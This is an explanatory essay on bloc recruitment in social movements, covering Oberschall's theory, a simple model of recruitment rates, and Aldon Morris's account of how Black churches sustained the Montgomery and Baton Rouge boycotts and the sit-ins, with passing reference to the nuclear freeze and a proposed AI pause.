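# Bloc recruitment: how social movements grow through existing organizations, from the Black churches to the nuclear freeze and the AI pause

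## What is bloc recruitment?

Bloc recruitment is a way of building a social movement by enlisting groups that already exist for some other purpose, such as congregations, union locals or student clubs, instead of approaching people one at a time. Suppose two organizers want a town to boycott a department store that refuses to hire Black clerks. One stops shoppers on the pavement, but the shoppers do not know the organizer and have no reason to think anyone else will stay away. The other persuades a pastor to put the boycott to his congregation on Sunday. Several hundred people then hear of it at once from a man they know, alongside neighbours who will notice if they still shop at the store.

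The sociologist Anthony Oberschall introduced the term to the study of movements in his book *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973). The usual example is the US civil rights movement, whose bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, grew through Black churches, but the idea is also relevant to causes with less obvious allies. The nuclear freeze was a 1980s US campaign for a mutual US-Soviet halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. An AI pause is a proposed halt, usually by international treaty, to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each cause has movement organizations, founded to pursue it (the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, PauseAI), and possible host organizations, founded for something else, through which the movement might recruit.

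*Patterns of Movement Recruitment* (König 1999) reports that Oberschall defined bloc recruitment as the merger of existing voluntary associations into a movement. "Merger" overstates what usually happens, since a congregation that joins a boycott still holds its own weddings and funerals. By 1993, in König's account, Oberschall described a more modest process, in which organizers seek out the leaders of groups with goals close to their own, and leaders who join bring at least some of their followers. *Social Movements* (della Porta and Diani 2020), a standard textbook, has a still looser definition, which includes whole cells and branches but also "significant groups of members". These versions agree that the group is older than the movement and that people join through its leaders, its meetings and the ties among its members. They differ over how much of the group has to join. It seems better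 to leave that out of the definition and measure it case by case, because otherwise the evidence would exclude every partly successful attempt.

A congregation offers an organizer trust, mutual obligation and established routines, which a list of its members' names and telephone numbers would not. The members have known the pastor and one another for years, so they do not have to work out from scratch whether the person asking is honest or competent. It is hard to refuse someone who sat with a neighbour's sick mother last winter, and awkward to break a promise made in front of the choir. The congregation also meets every week at a known hour, somebody has the keys, somebody counts the collection, and there is an accepted way to make decisions. An organizer with only the list would have to build all of this before the boycott could begin.

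Organizers find isolated individuals hard to recruit and so put most of their effort into existing organizations, according to *Social Movements*, a survey of research by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald (1988). But a congregation's trust and obligations grew up around worship, and they may not extend to a boycott. Social ties can also keep people from joining, a point that *Networks and Mobilizing Structures*, a sociology reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, credits to a paper by James Kitts (2000). If the deacons think the boycott is reckless, their opinion will spread through the weekly meeting just as fast as a call to join would.

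### Friends, coalitions and endorsements

Most people who join a movement already know somebody in it. Della Porta and Diani report a study by Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson in which 60 to 90 percent of the members of various religious and political organizations were recruited through social networks, and another by Diani and Lodi in which 78 percent of environmental activists in Milan joined through personal contacts. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014), which uses data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations, starts from the established finding that being asked by an acquaintance is a key factor in who takes part.

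Such figures are at most indirect evidence of bloc recruitment. A woman who brings a friend from her bowling club to a meeting has recruited one person, not the club. The Milan figure combines contacts made through family, friendship and work with those made in associations, so it doesn't show how many activists arrived as part of a group. The finding that activists belong to more organizations than other people do is also only indirect evidence. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald offer several explanations for it: joiners may have more confidence that action works, they are more likely to hear about a movement, and they know more people who might ask them to take part. All of these could be true even if no organization had taken up the cause.

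In *Bringing the Crowd Back In*, Oliver (1989) distinguishes recruitment through organizations from recruitment through personal ties. She writes that churches, Black colleges and civic organizations were very important for "block recruitment" in the Black movement in the United States, and that ties of kinship, friendship and common residence were important too. In practice the line can be hard to draw. Della Porta and Diani class as bloc recruitment the case of Antonio, an Italian activist who set up an environmental group near Milan with former comrades from the local branch of Lotta Continua, a radical left group of the 1970s. But if they were former comrades by then, there was no longer a branch meeting or secretary to persuade, and the case looks closer to a man recruiting old friends. Shared membership may well still affect friendships. Chaeyoon Lim (2008), in a study summarized in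 the University of Wisconsin–Madison list, found that ties formed in civic associations were better than other ties at recruiting protesters, but found little evidence that close ties did better than loose ones.

Coalitions can also be confused with bloc recruitment. When a disarmament group and a pacifist group sponsor a march together, they pool people who already belong to movements. The march may be larger, but it reaches few people whom neither group had reached before. Bloc recruitment brings in groups such as a parish or a nurses' union, whose members joined to worship or to bargain over pay. Movement organizations sometimes recruit from one another too, and not always amicably. König gives the example of Students for a Democratic Society, a US student organization of the 1960s, in which one faction suspected the Progressive Labor Party of joining to spread its ideology and recruit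 members. The quarrel destroyed the organization.

Finally, an endorsement is a public statement of support by an organization or its leaders. It may open the way to bloc recruitment, and a movement can use it in publicity, but it shows only that someone with the authority to sign did so. Even members' own opinions are a poor guide to what they will do. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald describe a Dutch study in which Klandermans and Oegema interviewed 114 people before and after a major peace demonstration. About a quarter rejected the demonstration's goals, which left nearly three-quarters as possible recruits, but only 4 percent of the sample attended. That is about five people, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample. An endorsement by a leader, such as a bishop, is even weaker evidence that members will take part than their own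 sympathy is.

### Two meanings of "co-opt"

Writers on movements use the verb "co-opt" in two nearly opposite ways. In the more familiar sense, authorities co-opt a movement by giving its leaders a grant or a seat on a commission, and the protest subsides. Morris and Herring (1984), in *Theory and Research in Social Movements*, use this sense when they list co-optation with repression and bargaining as ways powerholders protect their interests. In the other sense, a movement co-opts something that another organization has built, such as a mailing list or a network of branches, by taking over its use. Both senses appear in a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*. One entry lists co-optation as a way for movements to gain access to resources, along with producing them, aggregating them from individuals and receiving them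 from patrons. The word also appears in a later heading, above studies of how outside money steers the movements that accept it.

From here on, "co-opt" means that a movement enlists an existing organization. The organization can also gain influence over the movement in the same exchange. For example, a church that lends its hall may expect some say over what happens there.

### How far does a host commit itself?

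"The churches supported the boycott" could refer to any of three levels of commitment: endorsement, resources or turnout. This report uses these labels to compare cases; they do not come from Oberschall or his successors. A hypothetical congregation of 300 adults illustrates the differences.

At the level of endorsement, the pastor signs an open letter supporting the boycott. This takes him an hour and may lead to a difficult conversation with a deacon. Some church members learn of it from the newspaper.

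A church can support a boycott with resources. Its council might open the hall to the boycott committee on Tuesday evenings, raise $600 through a special collection, and let the church secretary spend two mornings a week making calls for the committee. This would help the movement even if no church member changed where she shopped.

Turnout is the level at which members act. Suppose 180 of the 300 stop buying at the store and 40 take a turn on the picket line. These are the people the store's owner notices.

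The levels need not come in that order. A council might lend its hall while the pastor, worried about the mortgage, signs nothing, and the choir might join the picket without asking anyone. A signature is evidence of the first level, and money and hours are evidence of the second. Measuring turnout requires comparing the number of people who acted with the number who could have, and accounts of movements often leave out the second number. When an organizer announces that a church of 300 has joined, it could mean that 180 members are boycotting or only that one person has signed.

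### Why the idea was new

Oberschall was arguing against mass-society theorists, who traced movements to people who had lost their attachments. A leading example was William Kornhauser, who wrote *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959). In this account, churches, unions and clubs tie citizens to the existing order, teach them to compromise and penalize extremism. When rapid change weakens such groups, isolated and anxious individuals become available to any movement that comes along. Cut off from community and work, they are "free to reunite in new ways", a phrase of Kornhauser's that König quotes. Morris and Herring point out that this theory implies organizations hinder movements more than they promote them. An organizer who believed it would look for lonely people rather than approach a pastor.

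Later research went mostly against the theory, although König thinks its critics claimed too much. Kornhauser himself doubted that a totally isolated person, without even a family, would be capable of collective activity. And some movements do attract people with few social ties. Members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that the sociologist David Snow studied in the United States, approached random pedestrians and diners, and most of those who joined without a prior contact had few ties to anybody. Yet by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald's account, 82 percent of the 330 members whose recruitment Snow analysed had joined through existing ties to other members, though König adds that these ties were mostly weak. König conjectures that isolation helps recruitment in lower-middle-class movements such as New Age, and that dense networks help elsewhere. These conjectures are best taken as a warning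 that not every movement has to grow in the same way.

The economist Mancur Olson described a harder problem, now known as the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the boycott succeeds, the store's new hiring policy benefits every Black family in town, including those who kept shopping there. Let *B* be what success is worth to one person, *p* the chance that her own participation decides the outcome, and *C* what taking part costs her. A purely self-interested person joins only if *pB* is greater than *C*. Suppose success is worth $1,000 to her and the chance that she decides the outcome is one in ten thousand. Her expected gain is then ten cents, which is less than the bus fare to another store. If everyone reasons this way, there is no boycott, even though they all want it to succeed.

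Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the person contributes. If *S* is the value of that incentive, the condition becomes *pB* + *S* > *C*. But young movements of poor people have few rewards to hand out. Morris and Herring also point out that people do participate without selective incentives, and they list bloc recruitment among the ways theorists tried to account for this. A congregation already expresses approval and reproach before an organizer arrives. If its members come to regard the boycott as something a decent member does, that approval and reproach provide *S*, so the movement does not have to.

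In the 1970s these concerns contributed to resource mobilization theory, which explains movements more by people's organization and resources than by their discontent. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) kept discontent in the explanation but argued that a population's potential to mobilize depends mainly on group organization.

The school was divided over where movements get their resources. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald started from Olson's free-rider problem and referred readers to Oberschall for the detail. But in Morris and Herring's account, they offered a different solution, in which modern American movements get around the problem with money from affluent sympathizers and outside organizations, which pays for professional staff. Such a movement can afford an office and a lobbyist without the support of any congregation. Oberschall's approach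 supplies people who may have little money but already know how to act together.

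## Why should recruiting groups be faster than recruiting individuals?

Oberschall's argument starts from the work it takes to organize people who have never acted together. Somebody has to find them, convince them that they share a complaint, bring them together and settle how they will make decisions. Charles Tilly, in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), reports Oberschall's view that new conflict groups (groups that form to fight for a shared interest) usually reduce this work by building on existing groups, whether or not they mean to.

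An existing group has already spent, for its own reasons, much of the time and money that organizing takes. A movement that can use what the group has built therefore needs less of both than one that starts from nothing. This argument assumes that arrangements people made for worship or wage bargaining will also work for protest.

Tilly restates several hypotheses that Oberschall drew from this reasoning. In a community with few ties to the rest of society, mobilization will be faster and last longer, and bloc recruitment will be more likely relative to individual recruitment, the more organizations there are and the more people take part in them. Strong communal ties in such a community also make mobilization faster and easier. Where a community has hardly any organization, people can still protest if they share a sense of oppression and a target for their anger, but their protest tends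 to be shorter and more violent. Finally, most participants will be people who were already active and well integrated, "at least until the movement has become substantial".

Oberschall allows for protest among people with hardly any organization, so blocs are not necessary for protest as such. In these hypotheses, he also doesn't directly compare the speed of recruiting blocs with that of recruiting individuals. He treats quick mobilization and bloc recruitment as two effects of one cause, a dense network of organizations. A boycott in a town full of clubs and churches might grow both quickly and in blocs, but its speed might come from how fast news travels there rather than from the blocs. The claim that blocs are faster therefore rests on the earlier point about costs.

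So Oberschall seems committed to the view that movements usually recruit in blocs in well-organized communities with few outside ties. He also appears to think that a movement needs some kind of prior organization to be both quick and lasting. These claims are much weaker than the advice that any movement that needs to grow quickly should look for groups to recruit.

Tilly reports a rough test of the link between organization and action. Ronald Aminzade scored 21 occupations in nineteenth-century Marseille on how many organizations the workers had, how long these had existed and how often the workers had acted before. The scores correlated at 0.33 to 0.57 with involvement in the city's revolutionary movements. But because the scores include past action, the correlations partly reflect that people who had acted before acted again, and they don't show whether people joined in blocs.

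### Which communities should mobilize quickly?

Oberschall classifies communities along two dimensions. The horizontal dimension concerns the links among members. They may have communal ties, such as kinship or a shared village, or they may belong to associations, such as unions and clubs, or they may have little organization of any kind. The vertical dimension concerns their ties to other groups, especially elites. A community is integrated if it has many such ties and segregated if it has few. Together the dimensions give six types of community, for which Oberschall's expectations, in Tilly's account, are roughly these:

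| | Communal ties | Associations | Little organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Segregated** | Quick and easy mobilization into opposition | Quick and lasting mobilization, often in blocs | Occasional protest, brief and more violent |
| **Integrated** | Ties to elites hold mobilization back | Ties to elites hold mobilization back | Rarely any action |

The horizontal part follows from the argument about costs, but two invented mill towns may help explain the vertical part. Both towns may have a chapel and a burial club. In one, the mill's manager attends the same chapel as the workers, finds apprenticeships for their sons and listens to complaints after the service. In the other, the manager lives in a distant city and nobody has met him. The workers who know their manager have favours to lose and a quieter way to complain, and their leaders have the most to lose. A leader who calls a strike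 in the other town has no friendship with the manager to lose.

König's account of poor people's movements fits badly with Oberschall's view that a community's ties to those above it are a constraint. Poor people, he argues, often have dense and stable networks because they rely on one another for everyday goods, yet these networks seldom produce a movement until an outsider with more money or education takes a central place in them. If so, a segregated community may need the kind of tie that Oberschall regards as a constraint. König offers his argument as a conjecture, and the two positions may be compatible, since a tie to a sympathetic lawyer is different from a tie to the landlord. Whether the people above a community would lose by its protest may matter more than how many ties it has to them.

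Tilly thinks Oberschall focuses too exclusively on prior organization and gives too little weight to people's interests, strategy and power, and to the repression they face. He also thinks the word "recruitment" suits unions, parties and churches better than older forms of protest. Eighteenth-century countrymen tore down poorhouses and then went back to their shops and fields, and the artisans of Paris built barricades in 1848 in the streets near their workshops. They acted with people they lived and worked among, without joining an organization. This second objection has less force for modern campaigns, which have committees and membership forms.

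A different limitation matters more for the nuclear freeze and the AI pause. Oberschall's hypotheses concern communities with their own grievance against someone else. A suburban parish considering the nuclear freeze faces the same danger as everyone else, including the families of the people who design the missiles, and some of its members may work for the government or its contractors. In Oberschall's table it belongs among the integrated communities, where he expected less mobilization. Recruiting the parish as a group might still take less effort than recruiting its members one by one, but his hypotheses give no reason to expect it to mobilize quickly.

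### Where the savings come from

At least four mechanisms could make a group cheaper to recruit than the same number of strangers.

One reason is that leaders bring followers. An organizer has to get each person through several stages. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list on networks, Klandermans and Oegema separated these stages in their study of the Dutch peace demonstration: a person cares about the issue, learns of the event, decides to go, and goes. Ties to other people were the strongest predictor of learning of the event and deciding to attend. A pastor who speaks on Sunday can help with both. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) point out in *Open and Closed Mobilization Patterns* that, in the same Dutch research, the organizers had targeted everyone who took part.

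However, the pastor cannot go in his members' place. They may accept his judgement on a funeral or a family quarrel and still think he has no say in where they buy shoes. A leader can more reliably get members to listen to a movement than to join it.

The group's solidarity should also weaken free riding. One explanation is that a congregation's approval and reproach work as selective incentives. Fireman and Gamson (1977), in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, object to this kind of explanation, which they find in Oberschall and in McCarthy and Zald. If people took part only for selective incentives, they argue, shared interests would be irrelevant, and organizers should advertise the incentives instead of the cause. Movements would also keep losing recruits to businesses and social clubs, which can offer better rewards because they don't have to spend anything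 on a collective goal.

Fireman and Gamson's best example is the fight to found the first big unions. Employers could hire, promote and fire workers according to their attitude to the union, and they had more status symbols and social occasions to offer than a struggling union did, but workers organized anyway. Fireman and Gamson conclude that organizers usually succeed by building solidarity, making people aware of common interests and creating opportunities to act on them.

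This is a strong argument against explaining unions by material rewards. It is less decisive against explaining them by reproach, since an employer can offer better picnics than a union but cannot easily buy the good opinion of a man's workmates. Fireman and Gamson agree with Oberschall that prior organization matters a great deal, but they disagree about why. The reason affects what an organizer should do. Suppose the department store also sells by mail, so that nobody can see who breaks the boycott. If the congregation was boycotting out of fear of reproach, mail orders will rise. If the members feel loyal to one another and think the cause is theirs, they mostly won't order. In that case the organizer has to persuade the members as well as the pastor.

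Recruiting an existing group also saves time and money on meetings. Suppose the boycott committee wants 60 people at its own weekly meeting. It must rent a hall, and if it telephones each person for three minutes beforehand, the calls take three hours a week. At the church, the 60 people were coming anyway. But the committee is then using resources that other groups also need. Tilly observes that groups often compete in this way, so that a person who gives all his time to a religious sect has none left for a union. Similarly, when the boycott committee has the church hall on Tuesday, the choir has to practise somewhere else.

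Movements can manage without recruiting whole groups, particularly if they mainly need money. In a paper from the early 1980s, summarized in a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list on movement organizations, John McCarthy compared the two sides of the US abortion conflict. The pro-life side had little money but could draw on volunteers and church support. The pro-choice side, whose supporters had no comparable ties to one another, relied on donations from people scattered across the country. The same list includes a study of the John Birch Society, a right-wing US organization, in which Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman treat action as something organizers mobilize locally and money as something they mobilize nationally. Recruiting through existing groups probably helps a movement much more when it needs people for a picket line than when it needs money for a lobbyist.

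Recruiting a group is also faster because its members see one another commit. Walgrave and Wouters note that protest can spread when people in a network simply observe what others do. Oliver adds more generally that one action can make another more likely by changing what people believe or know, or by creating an occasion for it. If forty people at a church meeting raise their hands to join a boycott, everyone there learns that more than a handful will take part, and those who raised their hands know that others saw them.

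A small model shows why it might matter that the observers know one another. Suppose ten people sit in a row, each person knows the two nearest people on either side, and nobody will join the boycott until two people they know have joined. Once the two at the left end join, the third person joins because she knows both of them. The fourth then joins because he knows the second and third, and so on to the end of the row. Now suppose that one of the ten has a cousin at a church across town, where nobody else has heard of the boycott. The cousin hears about it as quickly as anyone in the row, but she stays out because she knows only one participant. A single tie can carry news, but it can't spread behaviour that needs encouragement from several people, which the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007) call a complex contagion. A movement may therefore spread more easily from ten recruits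 in one church, who can encourage the people around them together, than from one recruit in each of ten churches.

The same row can also block recruitment. If the third person refuses, the fourth knows only one participant, the fifth knows none, and the boycott stops at two. James Kitts (2000), in *Mobilizing in Black Boxes*, calls this double effect of ties "multivalence" and separates the value of a tie from the direction of its pressure. A much-loved deacon who opposes the boycott is a valued tie, but the pressure is against joining. An unpopular neighbour who urges people to join may put them off. Counting a congregation's ties therefore won't show whether the congregation will help recruitment.

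Recruiting a whole community carries a risk, because people who can act together can also refuse together. Tilly describes how European states often set each commune a quota of conscripts and let the commune choose the men, frequently by drawing lots, which spared officials from finding recruits one by one. But when France's revolutionary government demanded conscripts in 1793, whole communities in the Vendée, in western France, united to resist, and a counterrevolution began. Movements usually cannot compel people as those officials did, but they face a similar risk when they recruit groups.

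### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much of the argument depends on each quantity. Suppose an organizer spends *H* hours trying to win over the leader of one group. The leader agrees with probability *a*, the group has *m* members, and a share *t* of them take part if the leader agrees. The expected number of participants per organizer-hour is then

*a* · *m* · *t* / *H*.

If the organizer instead approaches strangers, spending *h* hours on each, and a share *r* of them take part, the expected number of participants per hour is *r* / *h*.

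Suppose an organizer approaches congregations of 300 members. Each one takes 40 hours, spent on conversations with the pastor, a supper with the deacons and two visits to the church council. Three pastors in ten agree, and where the pastor agrees, one member in five takes part. The organizer therefore recruits an average of 0.3 × 300 × 0.2 / 40, or 0.45 participants per hour. On the street, the organizer spends three minutes (0.05 hours) on each stranger, and one in a hundred takes part, which gives 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2 participants per hour. In this example, recruiting congregations is a little more than twice as fast.

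The advantage depends heavily on turnout. With the other numbers fixed, the bloc rate is 2.25 × *t*, which equals the 0.2 rate for strangers when *t* is about 8.9 percent, or 27 members out of 300. Below that, the organizer would recruit faster by approaching strangers on the street. Turnout that low is plausible. In the Dutch study, only 4 percent of the sample attended the demonstration, though this isn't an estimate of *t*, because the sample wasn't a single group whose leader had asked its members to go. If turnout in the congregation were 4 percent, the bloc rate would be 0.09, less than half the rate for strangers.

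Tilly defines mobilization in nearly the same terms, as the amount of resources a group controls multiplied by the probability that it will deliver them when called on. He adds that, as far as he knew, nobody had come close to estimating these two quantities for any set of groups.

The bloc method often fails, even though it yields more recruits on average. After 40 hours, an organizer on the street can expect about eight recruits, while one who courted a pastor has a 30 percent chance of 60 and a 70 percent chance of none. So with time for only one attempt, street recruiting will usually bring in more people. More attempts make the bloc method safer. Approaching five pastors takes 200 hours, and if their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. In the other 83 percent of cases, at least one congregation joins, and even one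 brings in more people than the 40 or so that 200 hours on the street would produce. Bloc recruitment therefore suits a movement that can withstand several refusals. The risk is greater if the pastors consult one another, because one refusal may lead to others.

An online appeal could also be faster than recruiting the congregation. Suppose the organizer spends ten hours on an article that 20,000 strangers read, and one reader in 2,000 takes part. That yields ten participants, or one per hour, which is a higher rate than the congregation's. The response rate is tiny, but the organizer spends less than two seconds per reader. Oberschall wrote when reaching strangers usually meant meeting them or paying for print or broadcast time. Whether blocs are still faster depends on how many online readers will do anything demanding, which can't be determined from a model like this one.

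Finally, a town has only so many congregations. A sensible organizer begins with the most promising leaders, so the chance of agreement falls as the organizer works down the list. If only one in ten of the remaining pastors would agree, the bloc rate is 0.15, and the organizer should return to recruiting individuals on the street. This would fit Oberschall's expectation that isolated people are underrepresented mainly while a movement is still small. *Social Networks and Collective Action*, a 1988 paper by Gerald Marwell, Pamela Oliver and Ralph Prahl, is one formal study of the choice of whom to contact.

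### What makes a useful host?

The mechanisms and arithmetic above suggest five conditions for a useful host organization, though Oberschall did not list them himself.

Recruiting a group works better when its members meet. An association with 50,000 newsletter subscribers and no meetings has a large *m*, but its members cannot see one another commit and have little reason to care what the others think of them. An organizer would have to recruit them almost as if they were strangers, though they are better prospects than people chosen at random. A branch of 80 people who have supper together every month may produce more participants.

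Members should also trust their leaders on the matter in question. A union secretary who has won three pay rises has shown good judgement about employers, but members may not trust the secretary's judgement about missiles. It also helps to know how the leader got the post, because a president who won an uncontested election with thirty votes can sign a statement but may bring few followers.

The cause should fit the host organization's purpose. Tilly remarks that groups care about what kind of goods they pursue, and that labour unions do not usually want papal dispensations. A good fit makes it easier for a leader to agree and gives members a reason to act that they already accept. A nurses' union asked to support disarmament could discuss how its hospitals would cope with burn victims after a nuclear attack, which is clearly relevant to nurses' work. The same nurses might reasonably decline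 to take a position on the design of missile guidance systems because the subject is outside their field.

A host also needs resources that it controls, such as a room, a paid secretary, or a fund that the council can spend without asking anyone. A host without these can still turn out its members, but the movement has to pay for the meetings and loses much of the saving from recruiting a group.

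The last condition is independence from the movement's opponents. If the church owes its mortgage to a bank and the department store's owner sits on the bank's board, the pastor has a reason to refuse to join the boycott, and arguments for the boycott won't remove it. This is the vertical dimension of Oberschall's classification applied to a single organization. A church can also depend on opponents through its members, as it would if a third of its families worked at the store.

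The conditions about resources and independence often conflict. Organizations with large budgets and good premises frequently depend on donors, employers or governments who would dislike the protest, while independent organizations are often poor. The organizer may have to choose between a congregation that is independent of the store but has no hall and one with a good hall that the store's owner helped to build.

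## What did Aldon Morris find in the Black churches?

The civil rights movement is the usual example of bloc recruitment. The sociologist Aldon Morris studied it in detail in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), asking how people with few votes and little money kept up mass protest across the US South from 1953 to 1963. He concluded that they already controlled most of what a movement needs, and that much of it was in their churches.

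Morris called this stock of resources an indigenous base. The essay *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* quotes his definition, which includes the institutions, leaders, communication networks, money and "organized masses" within a dominated group, along with the music, oratory and other parts of its culture that help people to protest. A city with many churches could have such a base for generations without any protest. It has a local movement center, in Morris's terms, only when people use that base to organize and coordinate collective action, a definition he repeats in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (1999).

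Morris drew on archives and on interviews with people who had taken part. In 1978 he interviewed James Lawson, a minister who had trained protesters in Nashville some eighteen years earlier. Andrews and Biggs (2006), in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, warn that such testimony can mislead in two directions. At the time, protesters had reason to stress local initiative, because segregationists blamed the protests on outside agitators. Once the protests were famous, leaders had reason to exaggerate their own part in planning them. Interviews from the 1970s are probably affected more by this second bias, which would make the movement look better planned than it was.

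### What could a church supply?

Most obviously, a church supplied people who were already gathered. By the 1950s, Black migration to the cities had enlarged urban congregations, and a minister could address hundreds of people at once.

A Baptist congregation also paid its own minister, so no white employer could dismiss him for a sermon. A Black schoolteacher usually depended on white officials for a job. In her lecture notes for Social Movements classes, Oliver mentions a teacher named McCain who lost his for saying he belonged to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then the largest civil rights organization. Church members were also more vulnerable than the minister, since many of them cleaned white people's houses or worked in white-owned businesses.

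Churches also had a routine for raising money, and their members were used to a collection plate being passed around. According to Oliver's notes on Morris's financial evidence, local movements funded themselves. The central office of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), which activist ministers founded in 1957, relied on national fund-raising, mostly among Black churches in the North.

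Morris also emphasized what happened during the meetings. Ministers had learned to hold a crowd through years of practice, so he treated charisma as a skill that churches taught rather than a rare personal gift. People who knew the same hymns could sing together on a picket line without rehearsal. Preaching about redemptive suffering also made nonviolence easier to accept.

But the churches didn't teach anyone how to sit still while a stranger poured ketchup on his head. The movement learned that from small organizations that had expertise but almost no mass following, which Morris called movement halfway houses. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, began to train Martin Luther King Jr. and others in nonviolence only after the Montgomery boycott was under way. The Highlander Folk School in Tennessee trained many local leaders. So even in Morris's account, the indigenous base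 was not quite self-sufficient.

It was also largely urban. Rural Black southerners also had churches, but they lived far apart and often owed money to the white landowners who supplied their food and housing. In Lowndes County, Alabama, none of the about 5,000 Black residents of voting age were registered to vote at the start of 1965. This suggests that having a church was not enough, and it fits the condition that a useful host should be independent of the movement's opponents.

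### Baton Rouge and Montgomery

Morris's earliest case is a bus boycott in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in June 1953. The city council had passed an ordinance that let Black passengers fill the buses from the back and keep whatever seats they reached. White drivers refused to obey it and went on strike. The state's attorney general then ruled that the ordinance violated Louisiana's segregation law. The Reverend T. J. Jemison and other Black leaders responded by announcing a boycott over the radio. Jemison had arrived four years earlier to lead one of the city's largest Baptist churches.

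Black residents made up roughly four-fifths of the passengers, by the usual estimate, and most of them stayed off the buses. At mass meetings held at night, they gave money for fuel so that volunteers could drive people to work for free. After about a week, the leaders accepted a compromise that reserved two front seats for white passengers and the rear bench for Black passengers, and opened the rest to anyone.

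Two people who were not ministers, Jo Ann Robinson and E. D. Nixon, started the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. Police arrested Rosa Parks on Thursday, 1 December 1955, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man. That night Robinson, a college teacher who led the Women's Political Council, printed tens of thousands of leaflets asking people to stay off the buses on Monday. The next morning Nixon, a railway porter and union organizer, telephoned the ministers, including Ralph Abernathy and King, who was 26 and had led his church for little more than a year. The ministers met other Black leaders in King's church that evening and agreed to announce the boycott from their pulpits. On Sunday the city's main white newspaper reported the plan on its front page, which spread the news to people the ministers had missed.

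In his memoir, *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958), King recalls that the organizers would have considered 60 percent participation a success. On Monday, participation was nearly total. Black riders had made up about three-quarters of the passengers, so anyone could see the turnout from how empty the buses were. That afternoon the leaders formed the Montgomery Improvement Association and elected King its president, and in the evening thousands of people at Holt Street Baptist Church voted to continue the boycott. It lasted 381 days.

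The churches contributed at all three levels of commitment. Ministers endorsed the boycott on its first Sunday, and their members had stopped riding the buses by the next morning. The resources came later. Mass meetings moved from church to church, collections helped pay for a car pool of several hundred vehicles, and the association registered the station wagons it bought in the names of individual churches. King also telephoned Jemison to ask how the Baton Rouge car pool had worked. King's own account shows that he knew of the Baton Rouge boycott soon after Montgomery's began, which supports Morris's view that one city learned from the other. Andrews and Biggs, following the historians August Meier and Elliott Rudwick, write that Montgomery's leaders did not know of the earlier boycott, which may be true of some of them at the start.

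Belinda Robnett argues in *African American Women in the Civil Rights Movement* that much of the mobilization depended on an intermediate layer of leaders, mostly women, who connected ordinary people to the movement. In her account, these women sometimes brought in the formal leaders too, so mobilization did not always start with people like the ministers. Robinson seems a clear example, because she had written and printed the leaflets calling for the boycott before most of the ministers had heard of the plan.

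Leaflets and a front page alone probably could not have kept the buses empty for a year, though they might have emptied them for one Monday. By January people were tired, white officials were harassing the drivers, and somebody had to keep finding money for fuel. Regular meetings in buildings that Black people controlled would have mattered most at this stage.

### Why did the ministers form new organizations?

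The boycott's leaders formed an umbrella organization instead of working through Montgomery's NAACP branch, its women's council or one of its clubs. These existing organizations had often competed with one another, according to Oliver's notes, and a group that took orders from a rival would have lost standing. The umbrella organization let each minister commit his own congregation without joining anyone else's. Similar bodies followed in 1956 in Tallahassee, Florida, and Birmingham, Alabama. A relative newcomer led each of the three. A newcomer had taken no side in old quarrels, but he also needed a congregation of his own to bring into the organization.

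Morris also thought the NAACP was badly suited to mass protest. It had a bureaucracy and a national office, and it fought mainly through the courts, which takes skilled lawyers rather than crowds. It was large for a protest organization, but by Andrews and Biggs's count its branch members made up only 1.5 percent of the South's urban Black population. Church members must have outnumbered them many times over.

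After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, Southern legislatures, governors and business groups tried to destroy the NAACP, and employers fired its members. Alabama outlawed the organization in June 1956. Within days, Birmingham ministers and their allies founded the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights, led by the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth. Churches were harder to suppress because a judge who could ban an association was unlikely to close every Black Baptist church, even in Alabama.

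This explanation fits Birmingham well. It fits Montgomery less well, because the association there was six months old when the ban came, and it can't explain Baton Rouge, where the boycott began almost a year before the school ruling. In those two cities, the need to unite rival groups is a more convincing reason.

SCLC extended the same arrangement to the region. It enrolled no individual members and worked through affiliated groups and activist ministers. Its first big project, a voter registration drive called the Crusade for Citizenship, did badly even though it used churches and civic leagues. Oliver's notes list repression, fear and internal problems among the reasons, and record that the ministers ignored proposals from Ella Baker, the experienced organizer who ran the campaign. The kind of action may have mattered too, because a congregation's support is less help to someone registering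 to vote than to a boycotter. A boycotter walks to work with her neighbours, but someone who wants to register has to face a hostile official at the courthouse, who can pass her name to her employer.

### How did Morris explain the sit-ins?

On 1 February 1960, four first-year students at a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter that served only white customers. By mid-April, students in more than sixty Southern cities had done the same. In a 1981 article, Morris argued that the protests "grew out of pre-existing institutions and organizational forms", whereas many observers had thought they were spontaneous. He wrote that students had organized them largely in activist churches rather than on campus.

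Morris first counted at least 16 sit-ins before Greensboro, and found that their organizers had often known one another through civil rights groups. In 1958, for example, NAACP youth councils led sit-ins in Wichita, Kansas, and then in Oklahoma City, where protesters eventually forced several lunch counters to serve Black customers. But few of the people who tried the tactic in these years had a mass following.

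Nashville, which had four Black colleges, was the strongest case. Lee (2010) describes in *The Nashville Civil Rights Movement* how Lawson and the Reverend Kelly Miller Smith trained a small group of students in nonviolence. The group held test sit-ins on 28 November and 5 December 1959, about two months before Greensboro. Lee concludes that Greensboro was only a trigger. John Lewis, one of the trained students, later estimated that 90 to 95 percent of those who came to the church in the week before the first full sit-in had no training. The workshops had produced a few leaders, and the untrained majority could find them at the church.

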